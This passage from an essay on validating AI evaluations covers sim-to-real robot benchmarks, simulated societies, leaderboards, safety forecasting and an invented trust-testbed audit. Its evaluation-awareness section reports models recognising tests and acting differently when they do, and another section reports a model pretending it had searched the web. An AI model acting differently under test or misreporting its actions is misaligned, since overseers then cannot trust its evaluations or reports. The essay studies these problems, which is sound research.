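In the original SIMPLER experiments, six policies on three tasks gave an average correlation of 0.92 and an average MMRV of 0.056. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER and two other simulators with real robots, using five newer policies and several kinds of change to the task. The correlations were:

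| Simulator | Changed appearance | Changed layout | Changed wording | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.09 | – |
| REALM | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.88 |

VLA-Arena ranked the policies in the same order as the real-world tests when the wording of the instructions changed, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one when the lighting or image quality changed. With only five policies, most of these figures are very uncertain. A correlation of 0.42, for example, has a 95% interval from about −0.73 to 0.95. Still, SIMPLER's good results in 2024 do not guarantee good results with later policies. *AutoEval* (2025) had already found that SIMPLER's accuracy depends on the policy. One policy often put an eggplant in a real sink but did very badly at the same task in simulation. A simulator's predictive validity applies to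 particular policies and conditions, so researchers have to check it again when either changes.

Some newer simulators predict real-world performance much better. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt real scenes from short videos. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 across six environments and was never below 0.81. They first had to train the policies briefly on simulated scenes; without this step, the correlation was too low to rank them. On LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some performed well and others poorly in reality. *RoboWorld* (2026), in which a neural network generates what the robot sees, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies. In *DREAM* (2026), the simulator ranked three kinds of policy perfectly, but its success rates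 were mostly 7 to 14 points too low.

High scores may not even carry over to slightly different conditions in the same simulator. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (Ide, Nishizawa and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that each picked up the right object about 98% of the time from LIBERO's standard starting positions. The researchers moved the object by 4 to 12 centimetres and kept only positions where a third model usually succeeded, so the task was still possible. One model now succeeded 89.5% of the time and the other 22.1%. This check needs no real robot, and designers of other testbeds could copy it by changing details that should not matter.

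### Simulated societies

Some simulations use language models to stand in for people, so the outside evidence has to come from people. If researchers are instead studying AI agents themselves, such as how purchasing agents will treat each other, it does not matter whether the agents play the investment game as students do.

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, asked whether researchers' checks on simulated societies suit each simulation's purpose. Besides judging whether the agents' behaviour seems plausible, researchers often rely on outcomes only loosely connected to the mechanism they want to explain.

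Plausibility is weak evidence partly because language models write fluent, human-sounding text whether or not they are simulating the right process. Larooij and Törnberg also note that different individual behaviours can produce the same group pattern. Simulated neighbourhoods, for example, may become segregated because the agents prefer neighbours like themselves or for some other reason. The models may also be repeating a pattern from published studies in their training data, as with famous games. When researchers ask a model to play a member of a particular group, it often produces an exaggerated stereotype, which may convince an observer who believes the stereotype.

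Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models*, sort threats to validity by type and by the stage at which they arise (input, process or output). The types are measurement errors, which concern the outcome, representation errors, which concern the people, and reliability problems, which concern whether the result is stable. Their example is a simulated Reddit forum for vegans, used to test whether a new moderation rule would make conversations less toxic. At the input stage, the personas may not represent the forum's real users, or the rules may not match what Reddit lets users do. During the process, researchers can survey the agents about veganism to see whether they have taken on their roles, and change the order in which they act to see whether this affects the result. Sen and colleagues recommend checking individuals separately from the final outcome,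 since unrealistic users could still produce a realistic level of toxicity. The framework helps researchers find threats to validity, but it does not measure how serious each one is.

Cross, Haber and Yamins, in *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement*, compared simulated agents with results from two experiments on people. In the first, a player could pay to punish someone who had refused to share money, and then played an investment game with a new partner. People sent more money to punishers than to non-punishers, and punishers returned more. The simplest agents, which ran on GPT-4o, always punished, so there were no non-punishers for comparison. Giving the agents different personalities produced some, but the agents trusted both groups equally until Cross and colleagues also prompted them to think about their partner's intentions. They then sent punishers 22%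 more.

The second experiment was a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. In some versions, players could gossip about each other or vote to exclude someone. Cross and colleagues looked for six patterns from the human results, and the agents from the first study reproduced three. When also prompted to consider long-term earnings, the agents reproduced five, but their contributions in the gossip version stayed flat, whereas people's had fallen.

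The three patterns that the unmodified agents reproduced are better evidence than the five, because Cross and colleagues added the last prompt after seeing which patterns were missing. Even the three are not fully independent evidence, since GPT-4o's training data may include accounts of the original experiments from 2014 and 2016. Predicting something that nobody has yet observed in people would be a stronger test. Cross and colleagues made such a prediction from a simulation in which 64.8% of agents punished when their future partner would find out and 48.9% did when the decision was private. They attribute the difference to concern for reputation. But until people play both versions, this is a result about GPT-4o with a particular set of prompts.

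### Rankings and forecasts for language-model agents

Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) also address predictive validity in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*. They argue that average scores on public leaderboards are a poor guide to which agent to deploy, and that leaderboards should instead reward results that hold up in new conditions. Their main evidence is a contest in which 149 teams built agents for industrial maintenance. The correlation between the public ranking and the ranking on hidden tests was 0.69 for planning tasks, across 20 teams, but −0.13 for carrying out tasks, across 13 teams, with an interval from about −0.64 to 0.45.

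These results give a reason for caution, but they do not show that leaderboards fail to predict deployed performance. The hidden tests were also tests, and nobody measured how the agents did in a factory. Patel and colleagues treat the second correlation as only suggestive. The 20 planning teams had just eight different public scores, so many were tied and the public ranking could not have predicted the hidden one very precisely. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) provides evidence on the other side, although it did not measure deployment either. It used results on some tasks to predict agents' overall standing on eight benchmarks. With a good choice of tasks, about 90% of pairs of agents came out in the right order even in the worst case, but predictions of their actual scores could be very poor.

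Patel and colleagues propose three tests that designers can run without field data: holding back some scenarios at random, holding back a whole type of scenario, and rewording the scenarios or adding irrelevant details. Designers of a trust testbed could rank agents on office tasks and check whether the ranking holds for purchasing tasks. If it doesn't, it is unlikely to hold in a real company, but holding for both kinds of task doesn't show that it will.

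Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used OpenAI's data from real use to check forecasts directly. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. The share of these replies that showed a given kind of misbehaviour was their forecast of its rate in the new model. After release, they measured the actual rate in real conversations.

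Across 60 comparisons, forecasts and outcomes correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are consistently much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model. They were more useful where the rate changed by at least half, getting the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories where they could be compared with an existing test made of difficult prompts, the forecasts were right 92% of the time, against 54% for the test.

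The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and found that changes in what users asked mattered less.

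### Models that recognise a test

A language model may behave differently in a test because it can tell that it is in one. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, which is 0.5 for guessing. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still did worse than a simple human baseline.

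Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, and found AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. Every model rated real conversations as less test-like when a Claude model had written the replies, a confound that makes a study's results depend on which models' conversations it includes. Questions that worked well for one model could also work badly for another.

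Tests are often easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in every group of ordinary tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The cues were mostly simple, such as exam-style questions. When the test consisted of real conversations with a new last reply, GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as often as it did real conversations.

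A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so developers also count how often a model mentions being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found similar rates in safety tests and real use, except in a test of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. It also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for signs of recognition there. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six open models represent test prompts and real ones differently, with AUROCs above 0.7. But a model could represent the difference without acting on it.

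The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Schoen and colleagues in which adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it took covert actions. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues that found at most small effects on open models' answers. In other experiments, the direction of the effect varied by model, so designers cannot assume that recognising a test always makes a model behave better.

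They can estimate the effect in their own testbed by removing cues. Suppose an agent recognises the delegation task as a test in 90% of runs and leaves 70% of jobs unmonitored. The designers replace the exam-like wording and obviously invented names, after which recognition falls to 50% and unmonitored delegation to 50%. If the cues affect behaviour only through recognition, then recognition raises unmonitored delegation by

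(0.70 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 0.50.

The agent would then leave about 75% of jobs unmonitored when it recognises a test and 25% when it does not. The original score of 70% would be a very poor forecast of its behaviour in real use.

This calculation assumes that the new wording does not change the task in any other way and that the designers know when the agent recognised the test. Both assumptions are hard to check. A separate copy of the agent may spot a test that the acting agent never thought about, and an agent that did notice may not say so. If recognition stays near 100% whatever the designers change, they cannot make the estimate.

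More realistic surroundings can help. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the responses coding agents get from real tools. At first, a second model mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitator was given the original code and records of past tool responses, among other aids, the rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would produce. A more capable model might still notice a difference.

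### Behaviour with no field data

A reasonable objection is that the most important behaviour is often the hardest to compare with anything outside the simulation. Nobody has records of how future agents will treat each other, and developers do not want to wait for a disaster to find out whether a test predicted it. Even ordinary comparisons can be impractical. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compared its simulations with a real robot on only one task, because recreating the other scenes accurately would have been too difficult.

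Rare behaviour is hard to check partly because a simulation may be too small to include it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it. If the simulation contained no failures, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in a million, 30 times the rate in the example.

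Researchers can measure rare failures better by testing risky situations more often than they occur in real use and then correcting for the difference. Suppose a system fails in one conversation in ten million, and all the failures come from one conversation in a thousand. If researchers can identify those risky conversations, a million runs on them would contain about 100 failures. The method fails if some failures come from situations that nobody thought to include.

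Developers can also test the method on earlier releases. Williams and colleagues did this and found that their method would have revealed calculator hacking before users encountered it. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about. Outsiders can do something similar with public data. When Williams and colleagues replaced OpenAI's private records with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, they still correctly predicted 63.9% of the time which of two models would misbehave less.

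For a trust testbed, it may be most practical to forecast a more common behaviour that leads to the rare one. For example, a company can record how often an agent skips a check on small orders, rather than wait for it to lose a large sum to a dishonest supplier. Researchers could publish a forecast from the testbed, run the agent on orders with a low spending limit, and raise the limit only while the forecasts hold. This would provide real evidence about small orders and some about slightly larger ones. It would reveal little about an agent that misbehaves only when the stakes are high, or one that gains an ability after the trial, such as moving money between accounts.

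## Weighing the evidence and stating what the score supports

A trust testbed can pass its no-return control and still fail with new partners, so researchers need a way to turn mixed results into one statement about the score. A claim usually depends on several assumptions at once, so counting the checks that passed is not enough. If a claim needs four independent assumptions and each has an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. More evidence for an assumption that is already secure hardly changes the chance that all of them are true.

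### Arguing from a score to a claim

Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, treats validation as an argument. Researchers first write down the claim they want to make and everything it assumes, and then test the assumptions. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a practical guide to Kane's framework, lists four inferences that such an argument may contain:

- Scoring: from what the agent did to a number.
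- Generalisation: from that number to how the agent performs across the test setting.
- Extrapolation: from the test setting to the real world.
- Implications: from the score to a decision.

The list helps researchers see which inference is weakest. Running the token game another thousand times strengthens the generalisation but not the extrapolation.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, adapt this approach to machine learning. They write the argument as

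M ∧ A → I,

which means that the measured result M and the assumptions A together imply the inference I. Researchers define I, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each one, and then cut I back to what the evidence supports.

Freiesleben and Zezulka's main example is ImageNet, a test in which models sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They conclude that a model with a higher rank on ImageNet is probably better at classifying images. They give up the stronger claim, which researchers once hoped to make, that error rates on ImageNet show how well models classify images in general. Of the 1,000 categories, 120 are breeds of dog, and about a fifth of the photographs could reasonably have more than one label. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, although the models stayed in nearly the same order.

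Salaudeen and colleagues start from what the claim is about. It may be a construct or a criterion, which is something that researchers can measure directly. This gives three main cases:

- The researchers measured the criterion itself. They mainly have to show that the test covers it properly and that the result holds in other relevant settings.
- They measured one thing and want to make a claim about a different criterion. They also have to show that the first predicts the second.
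- The claim is about a construct. They need all of this evidence where they can get it, and they also have to show that the score reflects the parts of the construct and has convergent and discriminant validity.

In the second case, researchers may not need to settle what the test measures. Salaudeen and colleagues take this point from Lissitz and Samuelsen, who objected in 2007 to treating every kind of evidence as part of construct validity.

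### Four claims and the evidence for each

Most claims about a testbed score belong to one of four kinds, listed here from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent got this score here | Correct scoring and a full record of the runs | The scoring program gives credit to an agent that does nothing |
| It would score about the same in similar scenarios | Repeated runs, with new stories and partners from a stated range | The score changes a lot when only the story changes |
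| It has the property | A definition, control conditions, deprived agents and other measures | The score stays high when the property could not have produced it |
| It will act this way in use | Forecasts that researchers have checked outside the test | The forecasts are no better than a simple guess |

Each claim goes further than the one before it, but researchers can check the fourth without settling the third, just as they could use Cronbach and Meehl's test X to forecast sweating. The third claim can also be true when the fourth is false, as when an agent trusts a supplier but company rules forbid advance payments.

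Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that the word "validity" has come to cover two incompatible concerns: whether a score means what testers say it means, and whether a particular use of it is justified. Weather forecasting shows the difference. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe GraphCast, a machine-learning model that beat the leading conventional system on several measures in the WeatherBench benchmark. But GraphCast often hedges by blurring its forecasts for later days, and the benchmark's standard measures often penalise errors about storms too lightly. A power company that mainly needs storm warnings could therefore be wrong to choose the model with the best score, even if the scores are accurate.

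### A worked audit

Everything in this example is invented. A paper introduces a testbed called Tradepost and claims that "Model M trusts other AI agents that have earned it". In each game, M has 10 tokens and sees what its partner did in 20 earlier games. M decides how many tokens to send, the environment triples them, and the partner may return some. Half of the partners have a good record and half have a bad one. The paper's trust score is the average number of tokens sent, and M scores 6.4.

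A second team audits the claim. It defines trust as sending tokens because M expects this particular partner to return some. Before running anything, the team writes down what it should see if the claim is true. M should send clearly more to partners with good records, and this gap should nearly vanish when partners cannot return tokens or when M cannot see the records. The results, each from 1,000 games, are:

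| Version | Sent, good record | Sent, bad record | Average (published score) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game | 8.8 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| Partner cannot return tokens | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| M cannot see records | 6.3 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| Story about neighbours lending tools | 9.8 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Story about data centres sharing computers | 6.6 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 4.6 |
| No story | 7.3 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
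| Language-model partners | 7.0 | 6.4 | 6.7 | 0.6 |
| Language-model partners, messages blocked | 8.5 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 4.2 |

M does well on the no-return control. The average falls from 6.4 to 2.4, so most of the tokens depended on a possible return. The gap falls from 4.8 to 0.4, so M was not simply being generous to partners that had behaved well.

With the records hidden, M has no information about its partners but still averages 6.2, which is 97% of the original score. The published average therefore cannot show that M trusts agents "that have earned it". The auditors can use the gap to show this instead, because it almost disappears when M cannot see the records and because they named it in advance.

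Rewording the story also changes the average much more than the gap. The average ranges from 4.3 to 7.6, while the gap stays between 4.2 and 4.8. A difference of one token between two models' averages in the original story would therefore mean little.

The most damaging result comes from changing the partners. The original partners were simple programs that could not send messages. The auditors replaced them with language-model agents that returned the same shares and had equally informative records, but could message M before it decided. The gap shrank to 0.6. It went back up to 4.2 when the auditors blocked the messages, so the messages had caused most of the change. M may have believed promises from partners with bad records, which the auditors could test by editing the messages. The result matters because the paper's claim is about AI agents in general, and many of them can send messages.

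The auditors also measured trust with a delegation task, recording how many more jobs each model left unmonitored when the partner had a good record. Across 12 models, this difference correlated at 0.20 with the gap in Tradepost. The 95% interval runs from about −0.42 to 0.69, so the two measures may agree fairly well or not at all. The auditors should report this check as inconclusive rather than failed.

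They also list what they did not test. Nobody replaced the partners with lotteries that paid out at the same rates, so M may treat a partner with a good record just as it would treat a good bet. There are no results from outside the simulation either. The claim that survives is:

> In one-round games without messages, Model M sent 4 to 5 more tokens out of 10 to partners with good records than to those with bad records. In the original game, nearly all of this gap depended on the partner being able to return tokens. The gap almost disappeared when partners could send messages. We do not know whether M would treat a lottery with the same odds differently, or how it would behave in real use.

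This is a claim of the second kind, with some of the evidence needed for the third. A name such as "sensitivity to partners' records" would fit it better than "trust". The lottery version would be the easiest next step because the auditors could reuse the whole testbed.

### Reviewing a paper with gaps

A reviewer usually has only the published paper, and Bean and colleagues found that such papers often contain no evidence of validity. A reviewer can still judge claims using only the evidence the paper does contain. Salaudeen and colleagues did this for three claims, using the paper that introduced GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

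Salaudeen and colleagues considered three claims about what a model's GPQA score shows, and graded the evidence for each as reasonable, as a reason for caution or as insufficient. "Reasonable" meant only that the GPQA paper had dealt with the obvious threats to validity. The narrowest claim was that a model can answer questions like those in GPQA. Experts wrote the questions, which supports the claim, although the selection may have missed some topics. A broader claim was that a model can answer specialised scientific questions in general. The GPQA paper compares models with human experts, but nobody had checked whether GPQA scores predict results on real graduate exams. The broadest claim was about general reasoning, and the paper could not show whether models were reasoning or remembering facts.

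A reviewer of the Tradepost paper could work in the same way:

1. Find the strongest sentence about the agent, which is often in the abstract.
2. List what would have to be true for that sentence to follow from the results.
3. Mark each item as supported, contradicted or not reported.
4. Calculate what the published numbers rule out.
5. Rewrite the sentence so that it needs only the supported items.

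Suppose the paper gives only two numbers, the average of 6.4 and the no-return average of 2.4. With equal numbers of good and bad records, the two group averages must add up to 12.8, and neither can be above 10. M could have sent an average of 10 tokens to partners with good records and 2.8 to the others, or the reverse, so the gap could be anywhere from −7.2 to 7.2. The paper therefore does not show that M prefers reliable partners. The reviewer can still accept that M sends more when a return is possible.

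The reviewer should then ask for the missing breakdown, which the researchers can calculate from their existing records. Hiding the partners' histories or bringing in new partners would require new runs. If the researchers cannot do those runs, they can narrow the claim.

Some gaps in the evidence are acceptable. Messick thought researchers could do without a kind of evidence, for example because their samples were too small, if the rest made a compelling case. But the other evidence has to support the assumption that the missing evidence would have supported. For example, a second no-return control would not make up for testing only one set of partners.

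Reviewers should apply the same standard to negative claims. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a contest in which every model was poor at predicting young people's life outcomes. The data may have been too few or left out important causes, or life events may be unpredictable, as some researchers wondered. Reviewers should apply the same scrutiny when every model in a testbed fails to cooperate.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the decision. Salaudeen and colleagues advise people to agree on an acceptable level of risk first, to demand more evidence where mistakes would do more harm, and to publish the reasons for the decision. The surviving claim about M might be enough for a researcher choosing a model for another experiment, but it would not be enough for a company that wants to use M to pay suppliers.

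### Whether validity belongs to the test

The audit treated validity as a question of whether a score justifies the conclusions people draw from it, as Messick and Kane do. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) reject this view in *The Concept of Validity*. They argue that validity is a property of the test itself, and that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

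The best argument for this view is that Tradepost cannot measure trust if models have nothing that corresponds to it, however well its scores agree with those of other tests. Scores can also agree without measuring the same thing, because general ability can make two unrelated tests correlate. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want researchers to study how an attribute affects the score instead of how it relates to other attributes.

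But one score can support some conclusions and not others. M's average of 6.4, together with the no-return control, is good evidence that M responds to the chance of a return but poor evidence that it can tell partners apart. A single verdict on the test would hide this difference. Borsboom and colleagues' definition also specifies what has to be true, but not what to write when the evidence is incomplete, as it nearly always is. They could reply that a well-organised argument may still be about something that does not exist.

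This is a practical worry for language models. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* reports on a workshop where researchers discussed whether anyone can measure hidden traits in AI systems and whether human concepts such as reasoning apply to these systems.

The two sides would disagree less about which experiments to run. Messick wrote that studying the processes behind people's answers might provide the most revealing evidence, which is close to what Borsboom and colleagues recommend. Hiding the records and preventing returns are both experiments of this kind. Researchers can also use the two conditions from Borsboom and colleagues as assumptions in an argument like Kane's. The third claim, that the agent has the property, depends on both conditions. The claim that M sends more to partners with good records depends on neither, so it would hold even if models had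 nothing like trust.

### Whether a ranking needs a construct

A different objection to this work is that a benchmark can be useful without measuring any named concept. Moritz Hardt argues this in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an article from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems that previews Hardt's 2025 book of the same title. According to statistical theory, researchers should keep their test data locked away. Machine-learning researchers put theirs online and competed on the same data for years, which should have made the results worthless.

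Yet models rank in largely the same order on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten categories. ImageNot is a dataset built to match ImageNet in size but differ from it as much as possible in every other way. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the order was the same. The accuracy figures did not carry over, so Hardt considers rankings rather than scores the main scientific product of benchmarks. Engineers could use rankings to find better methods without agreeing on a definition of seeing.

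Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, object that when such a test has a grand name, researchers use high scores to support claims that go far beyond its tasks. Their title refers to a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to show everything in the world. Calling a benchmark a test of "language understanding" similarly implies full coverage, although it contains a limited set of tasks that particular people chose. Raji and colleagues do not deny that benchmarks are useful, so Hardt's evidence about rankings does not address their objection. Even if engineers can ignore the name, readers outside the field often have little else to go on.

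Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, argues that both sides are right because they are talking about different uses. Developers use a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change is an improvement. Regulators and customers need a certificate, which shows that a system is good enough. A developer who misreads a benchmark result wastes some training time, whereas a mistaken certificate can harm people who had no part in the test. Problems arise when someone uses a development score to certify a system without new evidence.

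Koyejo adds that using a benchmark as a compass also has to be justified, and Hardt accepts that rankings have become less dependable. This is because one language model may have seen more material like the test during training than another, just as a weaker student may have prepared better for an exam. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the test. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a few weak models can also change the order of the best ones. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but believes researchers can fix them.

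This defence is weaker for trust testbeds than for ImageNet. Trust rankings can reverse when the partners change, so designers have to show that the order is stable. They also have to explain why a higher score is better, which is obvious for correct labels but not for tokens sent. A model that sends more tokens may only be ignoring how its partners behave, as the risk-seeking o3-mini did in the investment game.
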